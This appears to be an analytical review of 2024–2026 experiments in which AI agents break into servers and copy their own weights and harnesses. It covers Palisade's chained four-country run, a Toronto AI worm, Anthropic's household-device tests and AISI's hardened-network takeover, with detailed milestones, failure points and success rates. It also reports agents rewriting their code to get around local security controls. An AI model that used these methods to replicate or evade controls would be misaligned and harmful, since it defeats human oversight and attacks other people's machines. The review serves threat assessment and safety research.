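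Pan and colleagues reply that replication takes more than copying and pasting, because the replica has to run, accept new tasks and be able to copy itself. The agents also had to work out the steps themselves and deal with missing software, while a fixed script would stop at the first problem its author had not foreseen.

The better defense of the studies is that copying is a necessary step in spreading. If the models had failed with full access to a machine, they could not have replicated after breaking into one. Since they often succeeded, anyone who argues that open-weight agents can't spread has to rely on other obstacles, such as finding machines, getting into them and keeping access to them. The experiments provide little evidence about how serious those obstacles are.

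Fudan's results also seemed to contradict what AI companies had reported. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found that their models completed few of the key steps in replication, although those models were generally more capable than the ones Fudan tested. Pan and colleagues think the companies' tests did not bring out the models' full ability. This is plausible, because a good harness can make a large difference. AISI found that in late 2024 the best harnesses raised success on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40%. But the tasks also differed. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, while Fudan supplied the login for its container.

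The same difference helps explain why Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026). They chose that rating because the Fudan work and RepliBench pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and covers only models available up to mid-2025.

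The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the rating suggests, because a model could easily pass one test and fail the other. Fudan's folder already contained scripts for starting the model, while RepliBench's models struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch. RepliBench also tested identity checks and continued access, which Fudan's main experiments left out.

### Steps that work separately may fail in sequence

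Neither kind of study shows how often an agent could complete the whole process. Suppose the agent must complete four steps in a row, one from each RepliBench domain, with the same independent chance of success at each.

| Chance of success per try | Pass@10 for one step | All four steps, one try each | All four steps, up to ten tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | 0.002% | 7% |
| 25% | 94% | 0.4% | 79% |
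| 50% | 99.9% | 6% | 99.6% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 66% | nearly 100% |

An agent with a 7% chance of success per try at each step would score above 50% in every domain. But it would complete all four steps on the first try only about once in 42,000 runs, and with ten tries at each step it would finish only 7% of the time. With a 50% chance per try, ten tries at each step make success almost certain. How many times an agent can fail and try again therefore matters as much as its skill, and tests of separate skills don't measure that.

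The steps in a real run are not independent either. A model that is good at one step is probably good at the others, which makes a complete run more likely than the table suggests. But mistakes also carry over to later steps. An error in setting up a server may cause no trouble until the replica tries to copy itself, and an agent may lose information it needs later. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues saw agents hand work to helper agents without passing on the account details the helpers needed.

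The gap between doing individual steps and completing the whole process is closing in recent models. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete a simplified version of the whole process. Such tests may have to be simplified, because the most realistic one would release a self-copying agent onto the internet. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under real conditions.

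## The test that crossed four countries

Palisade's agents had to find a way into an unfamiliar server and leave a working replica on it, all in one run. Air and colleagues base their success rates on more than 1,000 runs on isolated networks. The run through four countries was a separate demonstration on rented machines, and they report no success rate for it.

### The set-up and its eight milestones

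An ordinary run took place on one server with data-center processors. Like Fudan's second study, it used two containers, which were connected here by a private network. The agent started in the first container, and the second ran a small web application that the researchers had written with a single security flaw. They wrote four of these applications, each with a different type of flaw common in real software. They gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and install a copy of itself, but did not tell it what the flaw was.

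Air and colleagues divided the task into eight milestones. To break in, the agent must find the web application, obtain login details, log in to the server and gain full control of it. To copy itself, it must locate the weights, get them onto the target, start an inference server there and receive an answer from the new model.

The Qwen models needed two agents because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a break-in uses up much of that space. Once the first agent controlled the target, it launched a second agent with an empty record to do the copying. The Claude and GPT models had room for both stages, so one agent did both.

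### Three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes

For the four-country run, Air and colleagues rented machines with one 80 GB processor each from three cloud companies. The original agent started in Canada. The servers in the United States, Finland and India each ran a web application with a different flaw and different login details. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction, which contained no attack code and no information about the later targets, and did not intervene after that.

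The agent broke into the US server, copied its weights and harness there, started the model, passed on the instruction and launched the replica. That replica did the same to the server in Finland, and the Finnish replica did it to the one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last replica was working and could have attacked another machine.

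In the four-country run, each replica went straight on to the next target, with no saved states or containers, and the weights traveled over the ordinary internet. In most of the tests on isolated networks, the researchers had saved the state of a target after a successful copy and loaded it as the starting point for the next hop. The four-country run therefore settled two possible objections to those tests, that people were joining the steps together and that the copies worked only because they shared a server.

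### Success rates against the first target

The table gives the results for all ten models against the first of the four web applications. Success means that the new model answered.

| Model | Runs | Runs not refused | Working replicas | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 10–33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0–13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 5–29% |
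| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 22–47% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 2–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 8–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 65–90% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 20–50% |

The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes sense in a test of capability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done it. But it also makes the rates higher than the share of all launches that produced a replica. With refusals included, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 59 runs (27%), Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 124 (7%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 82 (15%). Refusals were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of its runs against the first target, none against the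 second and 78% at the third hop.

The last column shows how much chance could have affected each result. A model that succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%) could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 47%. The rates also combine runs in which the researchers worded the task differently, so a different mix of wordings could have changed the average.

Air and colleagues' claim that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4 needs care. Both reached 33%, but both intervals are wide and the two models had different jobs. GPT-5.4 had to install the 119 GB Qwen3.5-122B in a single session, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own 54 GB and had a second agent for the copying. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47, which doesn't establish that the smaller model is better at this. The smaller model's successes do show that an agent can copy itself in this way without the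 larger model's hardware.

### What the 81% measures

The study's 81% success rate is easy to misread. It belongs to Claude Opus 4.6, which, like the other closed models, was installing Qwen's weights instead of its own. The highest rate for a model that copied itself is 33%, for Qwen3.6-27B. The Decoder opens its article with agents that break into computers and replicate themselves, and with a success rate that rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. It explains only further down that Opus was copying Qwen. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, separates the tests in which models copied themselves from those in which they installed another model.

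The difference matters most after the first hop, when the weaker Qwen3.5-122B takes over. If Opus makes the first hop and its Qwen replicas make the next two at the rates Air and colleagues measured for those hops, 9% and 6%, the whole chain would succeed about once in 220 tries. If Opus could make all three hops itself, with an 81% chance each time, the chain would succeed about half the time.

Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models will do as they catch up, which makes the 81% important as a forecast. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 3 to 12 months, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between May 2026 and February 2027. Such a model could copy its own weights, and each replica would be as capable as the agent that made it.

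### Where the runs failed

The milestones show how far each model got. The counts in this table leave out refusals and again cover the first target only.

| Model | Runs | Gained full control of target | Got weights onto target | Started inference server | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
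| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |

The closed models, even the oldest, almost always broke in. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got the weights across in only eight. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore came entirely from better copying, which meant moving a very large file, installing software on an unfamiliar machine and getting a model to run there. According to The Decoder, the researchers link the rise to progress in both hacking and coding. The counts support the claim about coding, but they can't show progress in hacking because the target was too easy. They also don't show how the same models would do against a harder target.

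Breaking in was a real obstacle for the Qwen models. Twenty of Qwen3.6-27B's 32 failures came before it had the login details. Once it had control, it nearly always got the weights onto the target, but it failed to start the inference server in 11 runs. Qwen3.5-122B, by contrast, often failed to copy the weights after gaining control. In 15 of the 30 runs where it had control, it never launched the second agent that was supposed to do the copying, and in six more the second agent failed to find or transfer the weights. All nine completed transfers led to a working replica.

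The two models with 35 billion parameters give a clearer view of progress because they are successive versions and ran on the same hardware. The older one gained control of the target in 36% of its runs and the newer one in 81%. The newer one also produced four replicas, while the older one produced none. With so few replicas, that difference could still be luck. If the two models had been equally good at replicating, all four replicas would have come from the newer one about 9% of the time.

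Air and colleagues say that failures after the handover to the second agent usually came from agents running out of room in their record, or from transfers timing out, "rather than capability limits". An agent on its own would have to work within the same limits, so the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. But these causes suggest that the rates could rise without a better model. The researchers used general-purpose harnesses, did not tune them to any of the open-weight models and did not train any model for the task. Someone who did these things might achieve higher rates with the same weights.

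### Lower rates at later hops

Air and colleagues measured separate success rates for later hops with only one model, Qwen3.5-122B. At the second and third hops, the attacker was a replica that an earlier agent had installed.

| Hop | Runs not refused | Gained full control | Got weights onto target | Started inference server | Replica answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
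| Second | 114 | 107 | 22 | 14 | 10 | 9% |
| Third | 94 | 90 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 6% |

If each hop succeeds independently at these rates, a chain of three would succeed about once in 900 tries.

The decline came from the copying. Of the runs that gained control of the target, 30% ended in a working replica at the first hop, 9% at the second and 7% at the third. The break-in itself went better at the later hops than at the first.

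One possible reason is that the agents left each new machine in a slightly different, perhaps less orderly state, which the next agent had to understand and reproduce. If so, long chains would tend to break down on their own, which would help containment. But only the surrounding software would deteriorate, because a complete copy of the model's weights is identical to the original. An agent could avoid the problem by installing fresh software at each hop.

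The data can't confirm this explanation because each hop used a different target, and the last milestone was stricter in chain runs, where the replica also had to launch the next agent. Air and colleagues conclude that replicas mostly kept the original's abilities. The counts support that conclusion for breaking in, but less strongly for copying.

In another set of runs on the isolated networks, the agent that did the copying also launched the next attack, so the chain continued without the researchers starting each hop. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working replica in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. These rates are based on only three successes, but they are the closest the paper comes to a success rate for the method used in the four-country run.

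### Why one chain proves possibility and not reliability

The four-country run shows that an open-weight agent can break into a server, copy itself and have the copy continue the process. One success is enough to establish this, no matter how many attempts it took, but it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed.

The best available estimate uses Qwen3.6-27B's rate of one third against the first target. If all three hops are equally hard and independent of one another, the chance of completing the chain is

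1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 4%.

Replacing one third with the ends of the 95% interval gives a range of about 1% to 11%. At 4%, researchers would need 19 launches for an even chance of seeing at least one complete chain.

The paper describes a single launch across borders and does not report how many attempts the researchers made. If this was their only attempt, either the agent succeeded despite having a 4% chance, or it was better than that estimate suggests. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

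There is good reason to think that 4% is too low for this run. The one-third rate is an average over several wordings of the task, and the researchers could have chosen one that had worked well. If that wording gave a 70% chance at each hop, the chain would succeed 34% of the time. The hops may also not be independent. Suppose that half of all launches have a two-thirds chance at every hop and the other half have no chance, perhaps because of a fault in the set-up. The first hop would still succeed a third of the time, but about 15% of chains would succeed instead of 4%. However, Qwen3.5-122B's results suggest that later hops can be harder than the first. Without a count of attempts, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

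A low success rate per chain would also be less reassuring than it looks. The calculation allows each agent one try, but a failed attempt does not destroy the replica that made it. An agent with a one-third chance per try needs three tries on average, so a chain of three hops would need nine. If each try took 54 minutes, the chain would take about eight hours instead of 2 hours and 41 minutes. Failure would slow the spread without stopping it, unless the failed attempts alerted somebody. Nobody was watching in Palisade's test, so failed attempts had no consequences, and the study did not measure how many tries a defended network would allow.

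### What the borders add

According to The Decoder, Palisade found that crossing a border was as easy for the agent as moving between machines in the same region. This is to be expected, because the internet delivers data to a server in Finland the same way it does to one in the next room, and distance mainly affects how long a large transfer takes. The researchers had also arranged for each machine to lead to the next, so the agent never had to choose a country or find out which one it was in.

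The agent met no legal barrier either. Palisade had rented all four machines, so it needed no one else's consent to attack them, and no replica had to open an account, pay a bill or pass an identity check. None of the four countries tried to block the traffic. The test therefore can't show whether national internet filters, export controls or checks on cloud customers would have stopped the chain. Three hops within Canada would have tested the agent's ability nearly as well.

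The borders matter to whoever has to respond. In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the paper, the host Nathan Labenz asks whom anyone would call once copies are running in several countries, and who would have jurisdiction. Palisade calls this a "jurisdictional nightmare." The experiment illustrates the problem but does not test it, because nobody in any of the countries tried to find a replica or get one shut down. Only the researchers stopped anything, and they had rented the four machines and knew where they all were.

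Although this small test crossed four countries, three companies could have stopped the entire chain if somebody had told them which machines to look at. The US and Finnish machines came from the same cloud company, which could presumably have switched off the replicas in both countries without any government taking part. In a real outbreak, replicas on servers that belong to many unrelated owners would be harder to deal with than replicas in many countries but only a few companies' data centers.

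### Easy targets

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the test considerably. They told the agent to copy itself, gave it targets with suitable processors and one easily exploited flaw each, and left out the usual protections, such as web application firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection software. Each application also stored, where an intruder could read them, the login details for its entire server. Real web applications rarely do this, and an attacker who gets into one usually needs further steps to take over the server.

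Outside experts focused on the test machines' weak defenses. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who compares the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thinks the research has value, but expects the outcome would look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also argues that an intruder sending 100 GB through a company's network at every hop would be very conspicuous. That is close to the size of Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.6-27B, which did better in the tests, is about half that size, but transferring it would still stand out.

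The paper's main reply is that its contribution is about what happens after the break-in, and that other researchers are already showing rapid progress in hacking. This reasonably defends the design, since harder targets would have produced fewer break-ins and so less evidence about copying. But it also narrows the claim, because the study's advance over Fudan's experiments was that the agent had to gain access for itself, and the researchers made that part easy. The results support the conclusion that an agent can break in and copy itself in one run, but they are weak evidence about how many real servers it could take over.

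### Is it only a worm?

A second criticism is that the agents did nothing new. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had carried out fairly standard intrusion tasks and that the mechanism would be familiar to anyone who has studied malware. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached". O'Reilly points out that malware has been copying itself between machines for decades, although he knows of nobody who has done this outside a laboratory with a language model that runs on the captured machine.

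The individual steps are familiar, but the planner makes the agent different from an ordinary worm. An ordinary worm tries the weaknesses its author programmed it to exploit, and it stops spreading once owners have fixed them. Palisade's agent met a different flaw at each hop, and nobody had told it about any of them. An agent that could reliably exploit unfamiliar flaws would not depend on one weakness, so a single software update would not stop it from spreading.

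But the study doesn't show how much this flexibility helps, because Air and colleagues did not run an automated scanner against the same targets for comparison. Scanners can also find common flaws in web applications, and a fixed program with a handful of standard attacks might have broken into all the servers too. That program would have been a few megabytes in size and run on nearly any machine, so it would be the better tool for a criminal who wants to infect easy targets. The agent's advantage should appear on targets that its sender did not foresee, and these tests included few surprises.

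Watkins also told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. That objection does not apply to a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B.

### Finding machines with a suitable processor

Ladish accepts part of the criticism. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the Qwen models are "only OK" at the task and that the shortage of suitable processors is a significant limit, but he disagrees that there is nothing to worry about. By his rough estimate, a few million computers among billions, something like one in a thousand, have a processor that could run such a model. He calls finding them a "somewhat difficult" search problem, but perhaps not a very difficult one. He argues that an agent could target the software developers who already have access to these machines rather than check computers at random. Human criminals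 have reached many developers at once by tampering with shared software.

If one computer in a thousand has a suitable processor, and one in a hundred of those has a weakness that an agent can use (an invented figure), the agent would have to check an average of 100,000 computers at random to find one it could take over. It could skip most of that work by targeting people with access to suitable machines, but they are among the better-protected people on the internet. Ladish's reply makes the search plausible, but nobody at Palisade has shown that a model of Qwen's ability could carry it out.

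The search may also get easier. In October 2026, KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reported that, judging by Anthropic's experiments, small models may be able to copy themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes within months.

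## Tests of spread through office networks and household devices

Every server in the path of Palisade's agent had the kind of processor that a copy needs, but most machines in offices and homes lack one. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto reported on an agent they had released into a simulated company network, and in October Anthropic published experiments with cheap household devices.

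### An office of 33 machines

In the Toronto study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The network included servers, office workstations and small connected devices such as cameras and printers. Some ran Linux and others Windows, and five represented machines with a data-center processor. Each had at least one security flaw common in real companies, such as an outdated program or a default password.

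The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB processor. It started on one machine that the attacker already controlled and knew nothing about the other machines. It then ran for seven days without human guidance. The researchers repeated this 15 times. The table shows how far the agents got in an average run.

| Stage | Machines per run | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
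|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the machine's flaw | 31.3 | 95% | |
| Gained full control | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Started a copy of the harness | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure matches the 23.1 machines exploited divided by the 31.3 whose flaw the agents had identified. The share is 70% of all 33 machines, the total they use for their figure for copies.

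The copies made copies of their own. The longest chain in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and two of the 15 runs reached a seventh. With one try per hop, chains this long would have been very unlikely at the success rates Palisade measured. But in the Toronto network, an agent that failed could try again or leave the machine for another copy to attack. A single attempt to exploit a flaw succeeded 44% of the time, so if attempts were independent, five in a row would all fail only about 6% of the time.

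By that calculation, the agents should have compromised nearly the whole network within the week. They failed to compromise about ten machines per run, so some machines must have been much harder than others. The agents had more trouble with web applications and Windows than with common Linux services. In two thirds of the failed attempts, the agent found the right flaw and chose a suitable technique but made errors in the attack code. A model that writes better code should make fewer of these errors.

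### Most copies carried no model

The worm is designed to make two kinds of copy. On a machine with a suitable processor, the agent installs the model's weights, an inference server and the harness. On a weaker machine, it installs only the harness, which sends requests to a machine that has the model. This allows a device such as a hijacked camera to take part in attacks even though it cannot run the model.

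In the 15 main runs, however, no hijacked machine ran the weights. The researchers had only 30 processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so all the copies used a shared pool of inference servers outside the simulated networks. Each copy's requests traveled back through the copies that had created it to the first machine, and from there to the pool. Disconnecting the first machine would have cut off every copy in that run, so none was a replica in the sense that Palisade's were. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, but the main runs did not test that property of the design.

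The researchers tested the missing step separately. They attached real processors to the five designated machines, gave the agent administrator logins for them, and had it install the model, start it and launch a copy of itself that used the model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 82%). Copying the harness alone succeeded in 30 of 32. Most of the gap came from failures to get an inference server running on an unfamiliar machine, a problem that had also stopped many of Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B runs.

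These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many true replicas a run would have produced. Suppose the agents took over the five machines with processors as often as the rest:

5 × 0.70 × 0.69 ≈ 2.4 replicas.

If repeated tries always got the model running, the number of machines running it would rise to 3.5. About 20 hijacked machines would have depended on the two to four that held the model. Disconnecting those few would have stopped the rest, at least until the worm reached another suitable processor.

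Two or three replicas could still have answered enough requests. Each processor in the pool handled three to six requests at a time, so 2.4 processors could handle roughly 7 to 14, and the pool gave each run about ten. The shared pool probably mattered most in the first days, when a real worm might have only one working model to serve all its copies. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their spread times may be optimistic for this reason.

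The simulated office also had AI processors in an unusually large share of its machines. Five of the 33 had them, or 15%, which is about 150 times the one in a thousand that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade estimates for computers in general. Guan and colleagues' estimate of supply is consistent with his. They calculate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center processors in four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory, which is enough for roughly two million servers with eight processors each. An AI company or a university laboratory might have a share similar to the test network's, but an ordinary office would not.

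### Five days to reach half the network

The worm needed about five days to reach half the machines because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. A conventional worm, which repeats a fixed attack, can spread much faster. But companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, so the worm's slowness alone would not have protected a typical company.

The network had no antivirus software and no active defenses, and nobody responded to the attacks. Every machine could reach every other, whereas many companies divide their networks so that a break-in exposes only part of them. Guan and colleagues call their layout a worst case. They wanted to measure how well the agent reasons about individual flaws, and they say the results do not show how it would perform if targets were sparse or the network were actively monitored.

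The pattern of growth is another reason not to project the results onto the internet. The number of copies rose at a roughly constant rate and then more slowly, whereas it would have accelerated if every copy had produced new ones at a steady pace. The fixed pool of processors may be part of the reason, since beyond about ten active copies, another copy adds requests but no capacity to answer them. The agents may also have taken the easy machines first, leaving the difficult ones for later. A bigger network would offer more easy machines, but a real worm would still have to capture processors to increase its capacity to run the model.

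### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The harness could look up published information about these flaws. The agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%).

This result matters for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw an old one. In this experiment, a model from 2025 could use a flaw from 2026 as soon as somebody published a description of it. An old model may therefore remain dangerous even after software companies fix the flaws it learned about in training.

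The 61% combines results for three flaws, and for two of them the agents had a document with public instructions for an attack. They succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts against those two and in 13 of 27 against the third. The speed is not new, since attackers were exploiting the third flaw on the real internet within ten hours of its disclosure. A worm like this could increase the number of machines under attack in the first days after a flaw becomes public, but owners who patch slowly are already exposed.

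### How much the harness contributed

Guan and colleagues attribute much of the agent's success to their harness. It divides an attack into stages, spreads each decision over several requests to the model, keeps notes on every target and supplies written guidance when the agent needs it. It also has ready-made tools for copying. The agent started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled when it had these tools, but without them it kept making errors when setting up its software on a new machine.

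The 88% is therefore weak evidence that the model could work out an installation for itself, as Palisade's agents had to do with general-purpose harnesses. It is better evidence that expert engineering can make up for a small model's weaknesses. Guan and colleagues think earlier evaluations, which judged models of this size too weak to pose a serious hacking threat, gave the models too little support.

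Building such a harness takes skills that downloading a model does not, which should stop many would-be attackers. But a harness is ordinary software, so once somebody has written and leaked one, others can use it and swap in a better model.

As in Palisade's test, it is unclear how much the model added beyond what a good collection of scripts could do. The agents did about equally well with and without standard attack toolkits, but the main experiments did not include a conventional worm on the same network for comparison.

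### Keeping the worm contained and the details private

The researchers kept every safeguard outside the virtual machines, because an agent with full control of a machine can disable anything on it. The agent did sometimes rewrite its own code after failed attempts, in some cases to get around a machine's local security controls. The host computers blocked outgoing traffic and offered only stored copies of software the agents might try to download. A separate check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test environment. Because an agent that edits its own code could also produce false records, the researchers checked each machine directly before counting it as taken over.

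The team describes the model only as an open-weight one published in 2025, and withheld parts of the harness and its tools. Only the team can access the code, though the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request it. The team informed the Canadian government before publication. They gave the worm no means of hiding its traffic or covering its tracks, so a criminal version could be harder to detect.

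This secrecy makes the results harder to check, because outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment without the harness, which may explain much of the success. Guan and colleagues plan to release the test network, which would at least let others test their own agents and defenses on the same machines.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

The Toronto worm could launch further attacks from a camera or a printer, but it still needed a large processor somewhere to run its model. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model could run on small devices instead. If it could, an agent would have far more machines to choose from. It would also avoid a weakness of the Toronto worm, which depended on a few machines with large processors.

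The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes three main results from their study. In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. In the second, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. The third test, of copying, used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices inside a closed-off network. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole copying process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

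With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. The eight machines, like the copies in the main Toronto runs, therefore did not hold the model doing the planning.

No test combined the three results. The 9-billion-parameter model did not spread, the TV boxes did not attack anything, and the model that completed the copying process did not run on the devices it reached.

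### Why spread between TV boxes would be slow

The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, so this is roughly 1,000 words an hour. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens (an invented figure) to take over its next set of devices, the writing alone would take almost three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a doubling time of days.

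A model that needs 15 boxes also has to capture 15 more to make a second copy. Cheap boxes have little memory, so each holds only part of the weights, and losing one would stop the model unless another box could take over its part. If each box had a 1% chance per day of being unplugged (again an invented figure), a single box would last 100 days on average, but a group of 15 would lose its first box after about a week.

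Such a group would have a reproduction number of a little over two if it needed three days to produce a successor, and close to one if it needed a week. Spare boxes could extend the group's life, but the agent would have to capture those as well. A smaller model that fits on one device would avoid the problem if it were capable enough to spread.

### The end-of-2026 forecast

None of the models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could yet combine the steps. Zhou and Freeman forecast that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate and say small replicators may become possible soon after.

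As of early December 2026, the forecast has a few weeks left to run. If a small model reaches that level in time, it will have shown only that it can complete the same simplified test. It would still have to get into devices whose owners have not left them open, and run fast enough on them. The forecast gives no date for either.

### The dispute over Anthropic's warning

Gregory Kurtzer, the Rocky Linux founder who had objected that the researchers told the programs to spread, also wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. In his view, Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability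 thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that the copying test involved no hacking, because each imitation device had an open port that accepted commands from the network without a login. He is also right about self-replication if it means that an agent makes an independent copy of itself, because GLM-5.2 never left its server. His point about agency concerns what a model tends to do, which the study did not set out to measure.

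The claim that the set-up guaranteed success is less convincing, because the other open-weight models faced the same open ports and failed to complete the process. The test therefore distinguished between models by their ability to carry out a long installation job across several machines.

Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this in the study itself. They wrote that the open port makes their result an upper limit on success in the real world, and they disclosed the separate server. The remaining dispute is over whether simplified tests justify a public warning that such replication "may be months away". The tests support a narrower warning, that the copying part of the job is coming within reach of small models. They provide hardly any evidence about how soon a small model could break into real devices.

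In the Toronto study, agents broke into small devices through flaws the researchers had planted, but their model needed a processor with 80 GB of memory. Nobody has reported one system that can both break into household devices and run on them.

### A hardened network with no planted flaws

In all these tests, the researchers had made sure there was a way in, so the results may not show whether agents can find one that nobody left for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in December 2026 on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no route deliberately left for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help.

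EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

The network had separate sections for ordinary office work, system management and research. The models had to gain administrator access to the research section without hints. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

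Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automatic protection software, but it had no security team and no AI system to respond to an intrusion. One of the Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. A set-up error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside world. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on.

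The set-up error weakens the result considurably, because it removed a stage that AISI had meant to be difficult. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and never succeeded, so the remaining stages were still hard. As recently as April, the best result on AISI's tests had come from Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network.

The change from no successes to success in every run, like the jump between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Palisade's test, suggests that a model's failure to copy itself is weak evidence that its successor will also fail.

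In the AISI test, the models broke into a network but did not copy themselves or leave anything there that could run by itself. Their method would also work poorly for a replica on weak hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would take almost six years at the speed of the 15 TV boxes. This comparison is rough, because much of that total is probably text that the model read, and models usually read faster than they write. Even so, an agent on household devices would have to look for easy targets or get help from a model on better hardware.

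### What each test combined

The table sets the designs side by side, with Palisade's four-country run for comparison.

| Test | Difficulty of the targets | What the agent copied | Distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, four countries | One planted flaw per server, no defenders | Weights and harness | Between countries | Three hops in the one run reported |
| Toronto, main runs | At least one planted flaw per machine, no defenders | Harness only | Within one isolated network | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
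| Toronto, processor test | Administrator login supplied | Weights and harness | Within one isolated network | 22 of 32 attempts |
| Anthropic, imitation devices | Open port, no login | GLM-5.2 directed the copying, but its own weights stayed on a server | Within one isolated network | All eight machines in 4 of 5 trials |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Strong security, no planted route, no human defenders | Nothing | Within one simulated company network | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 completed runs |

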